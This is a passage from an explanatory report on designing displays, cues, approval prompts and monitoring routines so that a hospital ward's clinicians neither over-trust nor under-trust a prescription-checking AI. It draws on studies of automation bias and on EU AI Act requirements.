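An AI can also influence a group that does not trust it. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) examined how an AI's remarks changed the language of human teams. Most teams did not trust the AI, and 77% of participants did not consider it a team member. Teams could resist an unhelpful AI's influence on words central to their task, but it still affected their wording on less central matters. One of the paper's studies used only a scripted AI that could not respond to people, so the effect did not depend on a sophisticated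 system.

The AI's manner also seemed to affect team cohesion. The teams' use of pronouns suggested that they drew together and excluded an unhelpful AI when it was robotic, but when it was human-like, they did not exclude it and their cohesion suffered. For the ward, this is another reason to be careful with human-like cues, which may make a poor AI harder to ignore.

The panel may also affect what the clinicians discuss. If it always lists the dosing limit first, they may talk about doses and forget to ask whether the patient still needs the drug. A trust questionnaire would not detect this, but the trial's designer could include prescriptions with problems the AI does not check for and compare how often clinicians notice them with and without the panel.

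### Two people and one display

The ward relies on the doctor and the nurse to catch the errors the AI misses. Suppose each of them misses 30% of these. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same error in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If a shared display misleads them on exactly the same cases, both miss it in 30%. When two people have the same miss rate p, the chance that both miss an error is:

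p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Doctor misses | Nurse misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 30% | 30% | 0 | 9% |
| Shared display sways them partly together | 30% | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Shared display sways them completely together | 30% | 30% | 1 | 30% |
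| Shared display helps each, but sways them partly together | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Display helps the doctor, and the nurse checks without it | 20% | 30% | 0 | 6% |

In the fourth row, each clinician catches more errors with the display, but the team misses more than it would with independent checks and no display. The display would look like an improvement in a trial that tested clinicians one at a time, so the designer needs to count the errors that both clinicians miss.

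Trust in the team should also depend on how often its members miss the same errors. Of 1,000 prescription errors, the ward's AI misses 160. If 9% of these also get past both clinicians, about 14 reach the patient. If 30% do, 48 reach the patient, although the AI, the doctor and the nurse each perform exactly as well as before. Trust in the team should be lower in the second case, but judging the members separately doesn't show why. The hospital could show the team its joint result on test cases, such as "14 of 1,000 errors passed all three checks".

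Real checks are rarely independent, even without a display. Some prescriptions are difficult for everyone, and the doctor and the nurse may have learned the same rules from the same pharmacist. A hospital therefore needs to compare the correlation between checks with and without the panel.

### When several AI systems agree

Agreement between AI systems can mislead people in the same way. The quiz players often revised an answer because the agents agreed. Whether this is sensible depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

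Suppose two AI systems answer the same yes/no question about a prescription, and each is right 80% of the time. With p = 0.2, the formula for joint misses gives the share of cases in which both are wrong. We can use that share to calculate how likely they are to be right when they agree.

| Correlation between their errors | They agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
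| 1 | 100% | 80% |

Two systems that use the same language model and read the same incomplete record are likely to agree often, so their agreement may add almost nothing to the first verdict. The panel should show agreement only with its accuracy measured in testing, such as "when both agree, they are right in 86 of 100 test cases". If one system saw the other's verdict before giving its own, the panel should not present their agreement as a second opinion.

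Disagreement between the two systems can be more useful than agreement. With a correlation of 0.5, they disagree in 16% of cases, and exactly one of them is wrong in each. The ward could send these cases to the pharmacist, who would know that each contains a mistake. Both systems are wrong in another 12% of cases, which this check would miss, so she should also review some of the cases in which they agree.

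### One display or one for each role

Showing everyone the same display gives the team common facts to discuss. If the doctor and the nurse both see "91% sure", they can at least argue about the same figure. A shared display is also easier to test and update.

Separate displays can fit each person's work. The doctor chooses the drug and the dose, so she needs the kidney result and the dosing limit. The nurse gives the drug, so he needs to know when the patient last received it and whether the AI has checked for allergies. Ulfert and colleagues point out that a doctor may be unwilling to rely on an AI while a nurse is willing, and suggest designing training with their different roles in mind. A display could also address the particular doubts or mistaken beliefs of people in each role.

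Different evidence may also keep their errors from coinciding, because a misleading kidney result would then directly affect only one of them. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it does not hold if both displays come from the same wrong record. The order of work may matter more. In the last row of the table on joint misses, the nurse checks the prescription before he sees the panel, and the two checks together let through fewer errors than in any other arrangement. But he would also reject some sound prescriptions, so the ward might reserve this procedure for drugs such as morphine or insulin, where a missed error does the most harm.

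Role-specific displays should never give different confidence scores for the same verdict. If the supplier shows the doctor "70% sure" because doctors are sceptical, and the nurse "90% sure" because nurses want quick answers, at least one of the figures is false. When they find out, they may stop trusting the panel and wonder what else the other sees. Scores can honestly differ only when they are for different questions, such as "Is the dose within the limit?" and "Is this the right drug?", and each display should show which question its score is for.

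A good compromise for the ward would be to show both people the same verdict and score, with different supporting evidence for each role and a button that opens the other person's view. If the nurse and doctor disagreed, the nurse could then see what the doctor had seen.

### Whether to show disagreement

The panel could also show when members disagree, for example when the doctor has accepted a verdict and the nurse has rejected it. At least one of them may have noticed something, and hiding the disagreement would waste the second check.

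People may conform before they have thought for themselves. If the nurse first sees "accepted by the doctor", the findings on third-party teammates suggest that the doctor's trust in the AI will influence his, especially if he respects her. The panel should therefore hide each person's decision until both have answered, then show both with their reasons. A message such as "The nurse rejected this verdict: patient received the same drug at 2 pm" is useful because the doctor can check the reason. If the panel showed only "the nurse does not trust this verdict", the team could end up arguing about the nurse.

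Team members may disagree about the AI in general as well as about a particular case. Ulfert and colleagues suggest that AI systems' numerical estimates of trust within a team could help its members discuss problems. In a large team, it might work to display average ratings. But in a team of one doctor and one nurse, a doctor who gave a 5 and sees an average of 3 can work out that the nurse gave a 1. A nurse who distrusts an AI that his superior likes may then start giving higher ratings, and the display would have caused the agreement it shows.

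The hospital should keep such ratings private and give them to someone outside the ward's chain of command. The panel can instead show the facts behind the disagreement, for instance that the AI missed three allergies in the nurse's cases last month and none in the doctor's. The nurse and doctor may find that both ratings were reasonable because they had seen different patients.

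## Detecting and correcting over-trust while the team works

A panel can pass its trial and still lead to over-trust a year later. By then the clinicians will have seen thousands of verdicts, the supplier will have updated the AI, and the ward may be treating different patients. The hospital therefore has to keep checking how clinicians use the AI and change the panel when their reliance no longer fits the AI's performance.

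### How over-trust develops

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when better information contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. For example, a nurse might withhold the right drug because the AI marked it "error". It can also lead to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a nurse might give a tenfold overdose after the AI marked it "no error".

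*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. The main causes of automation bias were trust in the AI and the complexity of the task, and high workload and time pressure made it worse. In one of the experiments (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were right in about 80% of cases when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

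Experience mainly reduced errors of commission, while errors of omission were about equally common at every level of experience. If the same is true of prescriptions, senior staff may be no better than junior staff at noticing an overdose that the AI has missed.

Knowing something about AI may not help much either. In Horowitz and Kahn's (2024) experiment with 9,000 people, those with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most relied on it more appropriately. A short training course could leave clinicians with only moderate knowledge.

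The review probably overstates how common automation bias is, because Romeo and Conti searched for studies that mentioned bias or over-reliance. Three of the 35 studies still found no automation bias, and their participants tended to accept advice that matched what they already believed. A doctor could likewise accept "no error" because she wrote the prescription and thinks it is correct.

A run of successes can make people check less, although it is weak evidence that the AI is reliable. In the earlier example, 8 of every 920 "no error" verdicts were wrong, so the nurse has about an even chance of seeing 80 such verdicts in a row without a mistake. If an update doubled the AI's misses, he would still have about a one-in-four chance of the same run. As he checks less, the AI will also seem to be getting better, because he will find fewer of its mistakes. If he rechecks half of the 920 verdicts,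 he will find about four of the eight mistakes, but if he rechecks a tenth, he will probably find one or none.

Workload has a similar effect for a different reason. A busy nurse may accept the AI's verdict just to save time, and a warning about the AI's limits would not give him more time to check the verdict.

The panel can also go out of date, because an update to the AI or a change in the patients may change the AI's accuracy. The ward's AI catches 84% of errors overall only while errors in adults' and children's prescriptions are equally common. If the ward began to treat more children and 80% of the errors were in their prescriptions, the overall rate would fall to about 76%, even with the same AI. A nurse who believed a panel that still showed 84% would over-trust the AI.

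### Following a system that has already failed

People may follow a machine even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), volunteers followed a robot to a meeting room, and the researchers then staged a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it.

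Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them students. Before the fire, some had seen the robot go into the wrong room and circle twice. For several others, it had stopped on the way, and an experimenter had said it had broken down. During the fire, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door they had come in through. Robinette reported that all of the volunteers followed it, however badly it had performed before. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

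The experiment measured reliance, and the volunteers may have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. They had little time to think, and some may have guessed that the researchers would not put them in danger. But in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. A calm trial on a screen may therefore underestimate how readily clinicians will follow the AI in a crisis.

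People also miss errors when they have more time. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a report on automated penalties in the welfare system. A university researcher had found in it references to publications that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that its team had used a language model. Public accounts do not show whether the consultants trusted the model too much or were short of time. Nobody who handled the report before publication caught these errors, although a quick search for the titles would have exposed the false references.

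### Cues that respond to behaviour

A display can try to correct over-trust by showing a cue only when people seem to need it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, proposed a method for tasks that a person can either do alone or hand over to an AI:

1. Record whether the person does the task or hands it over.
2. Count a handover as a sign of over-trust if the person would have been more likely than the AI to succeed.
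3. Show a cue if this has also happened in at least one of the previous two tasks.
4. Check whether the person's later choices change.

The method measures trust indirectly, on the assumption that people who hand over a task expect the AI to do it better than they would. Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that people may also hand over tasks to save time or effort.

The researchers tested the method with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. They told participants that people inspecting the photographs were right about 75% of the time, and an on-screen indicator always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. One group received no cues, and each of the other groups saw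 or heard one of four cues.

| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, bad weather | Correct results, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The 116 participants in the analysis had seen the weather worsen and could see the indicator fall. Even so, the group without cues did not inspect significantly more photographs themselves in bad weather. All four groups with cues did, but only the group with the written warning did so significantly more than the group without cues. That group was also significantly better than the group without cues at telling damaged from undamaged road in bad weather. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

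The written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea," appeared just after the participant chose the automatic inspection, so it was clear what to do differently. The other cues signalled only that something was wrong. This is a reason to put "Check today's kidney result before accepting" on the ward's panel instead of a red triangle.

But participants may have obeyed the warning without changing their opinion of the drone. The researchers had set the drone's reliability themselves, so the warnings always came at the right time. The experiment included no false warnings, so it could not test whether people would obey those just as readily. Another 78 people steered the drone off course and did not get far enough in time, which left only 18 to 29 people in each group.

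Later evidence is less encouraging. In a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. Romeo and Conti report that feedback intended to calibrate the students' trust did not help them recognise wrong advice.

### Predicting whether a cue will help

A cue is unnecessary if it will not change what the person does. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, therefore trained a neural network to predict how likely a person was to hand over a task, both with a cue and without one. Their program compares each prediction with the AI's own chance of success, p:

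benefit of the cue = |reliance without the cue − p| − |reliance with the cue − p|

Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of success, and the person has an 80% chance of handing over the task without the cue and a 40% chance with it. The cue narrows the gap between the person's chance of handing over the task and the AI's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.10. The benefit is 0.40, so the program shows the cue if the threshold is, say, 0.20. If the AI has a 90% chance of success and the cue would raise the person's chance of handing over the task from 85% to 95%, the gap is 0.05 either way, so the benefit is zero and the program leaves the cue out.

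In the experiment, 52 people either typed the characters from 60 distorted images or let an older image-recognition network do it. The network was right about half the time, and the cue was its confidence score. The prediction model was trained on data from 151 other people and correctly predicted about 82% of their choices in testing. When the program chose which scores to show, showing fewer had little effect on how well people divided the work. People in the comparison group, who saw scores at random, did worse when they saw fewer. That group came from an earlier round of data collection, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

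The formula works poorly for tasks the person is not very good at. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 50%, the person should always use the AI, and would be right 70% of the time. Matching reliance to the AI's success rate would mean using the AI for only 70% of the tasks, and the person would be right 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64% of the time. The ward's program would therefore also need an estimate of how well the nurse would do without the AI.

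An AI that adapts to people's behaviour can also make over-trust worse. In the image-labelling experiment by Warmsley and colleagues, the AI asked for help whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, initially 50%. In the first round, the threshold fell by five points each time the participant ignored a request, so the AI asked less often, and rose by five points each time the participant stepped in without a request. This may suit people who ignore requests because they know the AI is right. But a nurse who ignored requests because he trusted the AI too much would get fewer and fewer of them. It would be better for the ward to send ignored requests to the pharmacist.

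### Subtracting trustworthiness from trust

A more ambitious approach is to estimate trust and trustworthiness separately and compare them. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that does this at every step of a conversation:

gap = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

Both estimates run from 0 to 1. Suppose a person's trust is 0.85, the chatbot's trustworthiness is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.15. The gap of 0.25 exceeds the threshold, so a warning appears: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." A gap below −0.15 would count as under-trust.

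Small errors in the estimates can change whether a warning appears. If the person's trust were really 0.78 and the chatbot's trustworthiness 0.66, the gap would be 0.12 and there should be no warning.

Neither estimate was very reliable in the first test, in which 15 people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The trust estimate was based on whether the person accepted the chatbot's answers (about 85% of the weight) and on the person's ratings. Accepting an answer therefore raised the estimate whether the answer was right or wrong.

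The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A hidden observer then raised or lowered it after events such as an error the researchers had planted. Ding and colleagues chose the sizes of these changes by judgement and did not check them against data. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.66, so all 15 seemed to under-trust the chatbot before they had asked it anything.

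The gap exceeded the thresholds, which were between 0.06 and 0.08, at 103 of the 144 recorded steps. It would have exceeded even a threshold of 0.15 at about half of the steps. The researchers set the lowest threshold for legal tasks because they considered the risk highest there, but these tasks produced the fewest alarms because their gaps were smaller.

The warning had little effect by itself. The trust estimate did not change after it at 21 of 26 steps with apparent over-trust. Unlike the written warning in the drone experiment, it did not refer to a particular choice. Correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust, but mainly because the observer counted a correction as evidence of trustworthiness. The person's estimated trust also rose in three of the six, so a smaller gap does not show that people have become more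 careful.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a system should compare the evidence behind the two estimates instead of the single numbers. On the ward, the evidence might show that the nurse accepted 14 of the last 15 "no error" verdicts on children's prescriptions without opening the patient's record, and that the AI misses 30 of every 100 errors in those prescriptions. The panel could then prompt him to open the next child's record.

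### Making people think first

A warning prompts people to reconsider advice they have already seen, whereas cognitive forcing functions make them think before they accept it. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these functions with an AI that helped people substitute ingredients in meals. One made participants answer before they saw the AI's advice, another made them wait for the advice, and the third made them ask for it.

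According to Romeo and Conti, the 199 participants did about equally well with forcing functions and with ordinary explanations when the AI was right. When it was wrong, those with forcing functions accepted less of its advice. But they found forcing functions more demanding, and they preferred and trusted the simpler designs. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy difficult thinking.

Later tests of having people answer before they see the AI's advice have had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to agree with an AI's wrong assessment of a defendant's guilt if they saw it before making their own. But Spillner and colleagues found the opposite with advice on students. In a study by Cabitza and colleagues (2023), radiologists and cardiologists made more accurate diagnoses overall when they saw the AI's advice first, although wrong advice also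 influenced them more. Doctors who answered first sometimes held on to a wrong answer, and if the AI agreed with them, they could become complacent about its later advice.

People who answer a question before seeing an AI's advice can still abandon a right answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 203 cases, the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. In 94 of these (46%), the participant switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done worse if they had seen the advice immediately. One group also had to consider AI-generated questions about the AI's suggestion, but these did not significantly improve accuracy.

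On the ward, a one-minute check before each verdict would take the nurse 50 minutes a day for 50 prescriptions. Checking only the five that involve morphine, insulin or similar drugs would take five minutes. He should have to enter something that requires a look at the prescription, such as the highest safe dose for this patient. If he could just click "I have checked", he would soon do so automatically. The hospital should also count how often he rejects correct verdicts, because answering first may cause under-trust.

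### Alert fatigue and approval prompts

People who see too many warnings stop reading them. This problem, called alert fatigue, long predates current AI. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review of prescribing software by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often reasonable, but clinicians may also override an important one out of habit.

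Warnings about over-trust can become a nuisance because few decisions may involve over-trust. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 decisions do, and a program detects 80% of these but raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. It will show 40 justified warnings and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its warnings will be justified. With a stricter threshold, it might detect 60% of the cases and raise a false alarm in 2% of the others, giving 30 justified warnings and 19 false ones. The program would miss ten more cases, but clinicians would be more likely to take its warnings seriously.

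AI agents create the same problem when they ask for permission before each action. Suppose the ward's second AI asks for approval every time it opens a record while drafting a medication list. A doctor who has approved 30 harmless requests may approve the 31st without reading it, even if it would send the wrong list to the pharmacy. *Beyond permission prompts*, a 2025 engineering post by the AI developer Anthropic about its programming agent, calls this approval fatigue. In internal use, Anthropic cut prompts by 84% by confining the agent to certain files and network connections and letting it act there without asking. This is the company's own figure, and it does not show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

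The ward could similarly let the AI read the records of the patient it is working on without asking, and require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. The approval prompt should show the doctor what will change, for example "Send list to pharmacy: 9 medicines, 1 dose differs from this morning's chart". To detect over-trust, the hospital needs to know how often people approve harmful requests. A high overall approval rate alone is not a sign of over-trust, since most requests may deserve approval.

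### A monitoring routine

For each verdict, the hospital can automatically log:

- the versions of the AI and the panel;
- the type of patient and drug;
- the verdict and its confidence score;
- whether the clinician opened the relevant record before deciding;
- the clinician's decision and how long it took;
- any warning that appeared, its type and when it appeared.

Ding and colleagues recommend recording warnings and people's responses at separate times. Their own log combined an intervention with the change in the estimate, which made it hard to tell what effect the intervention had.

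The log does not record whether the AI was right, so pharmacists have to recheck some of its verdicts. A small random sample is not enough. With 8 mistakes in 920 "no error" verdicts, a random check of 100 would find no mistakes about 42% of the time. If the number of mistakes doubled, the check would still find none about 17% of the time.

The hospital can notice a decline sooner by also running the AI every month on a set of test prescriptions kept by the hospital. If 100 of these contain errors and the AI normally catches 84, it would catch about 68 if its misses doubled. Clinicians could also review a few past prescriptions in training sessions, including some with wrong AI verdicts, to show how many wrong verdicts they accept. Patients would not be at risk in these sessions. A short trust questionnaire every few months would show whether clinicians' attitude toward the AI is changing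 too.

| What the figures show | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians open fewer records and accept more wrong verdicts | Growing over-trust, or too little time | Compare busy and quiet shifts, then add checks or staff |
| The AI's accuracy falls, but acceptance and trust ratings do not | Over-trust, perhaps because the panel is out of date | Hide the old figures and send more verdicts to the pharmacist |
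| After a warning, clinicians reject more wrong verdicts and about as many right ones as before | The warning helps them tell verdicts apart | Keep it |
| After a warning, clinicians reject more verdicts of both kinds | The warning makes them more cautious in general | Make it more specific |
| Clinicians dismiss most warnings within a second | Alert fatigue | Show fewer warnings or remove them |

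A fall in how many records clinicians open is not enough to establish over-trust. They may have learned which verdicts are safe to accept, and so open fewer records without accepting more wrong verdicts. The hospital should look at figures for the whole ward first, because the pharmacists' rechecks may find only a few wrong verdicts for each nurse.

The hospital should decide in advance what would make it change the panel. For example, it could show a warning on randomly chosen shifts and remove it after three months if clinicians accept as many wrong verdicts with it as without it. Hiding an outdated accuracy figure will not immediately lower the trust clinicians have built up over a year. If the AI has become much worse, the hospital should switch it off or have a pharmacist check every verdict until the supplier has fixed it.

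The routine should start again when the team or its work changes. In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) describe trust in human-AI teams as developing through successive phases of work. Their framework is theoretical, but it applies to the ward. A new nurse has no experience of the AI and may copy a colleague's habits, while someone returning from a year's leave may remember an older version.

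### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on limits and automation bias for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The ward's AI could fall into this class as medical software, depending on its purpose.

Article 13 requires the supplier to give clear instructions to the organisation that uses the system. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The supplier would therefore probably have to tell the hospital about the lower accuracy for children, but the article does not require the panel to show this to the nurse.

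Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically, which the article calls automation bias.

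These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

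A supplier could try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a sentence such as "AI can make mistakes", but the evidence for such reminders is mixed. In a 2023 experiment on hiring by Kupfer and colleagues, people checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could make errors, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. The general warning in the chatbot test changed very little. Romeo and Conti also cite legal scholars who argue that the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias when people and AI make decisions together. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff can resist automation bias will have to count how many of the AI's wrong verdicts they accept.
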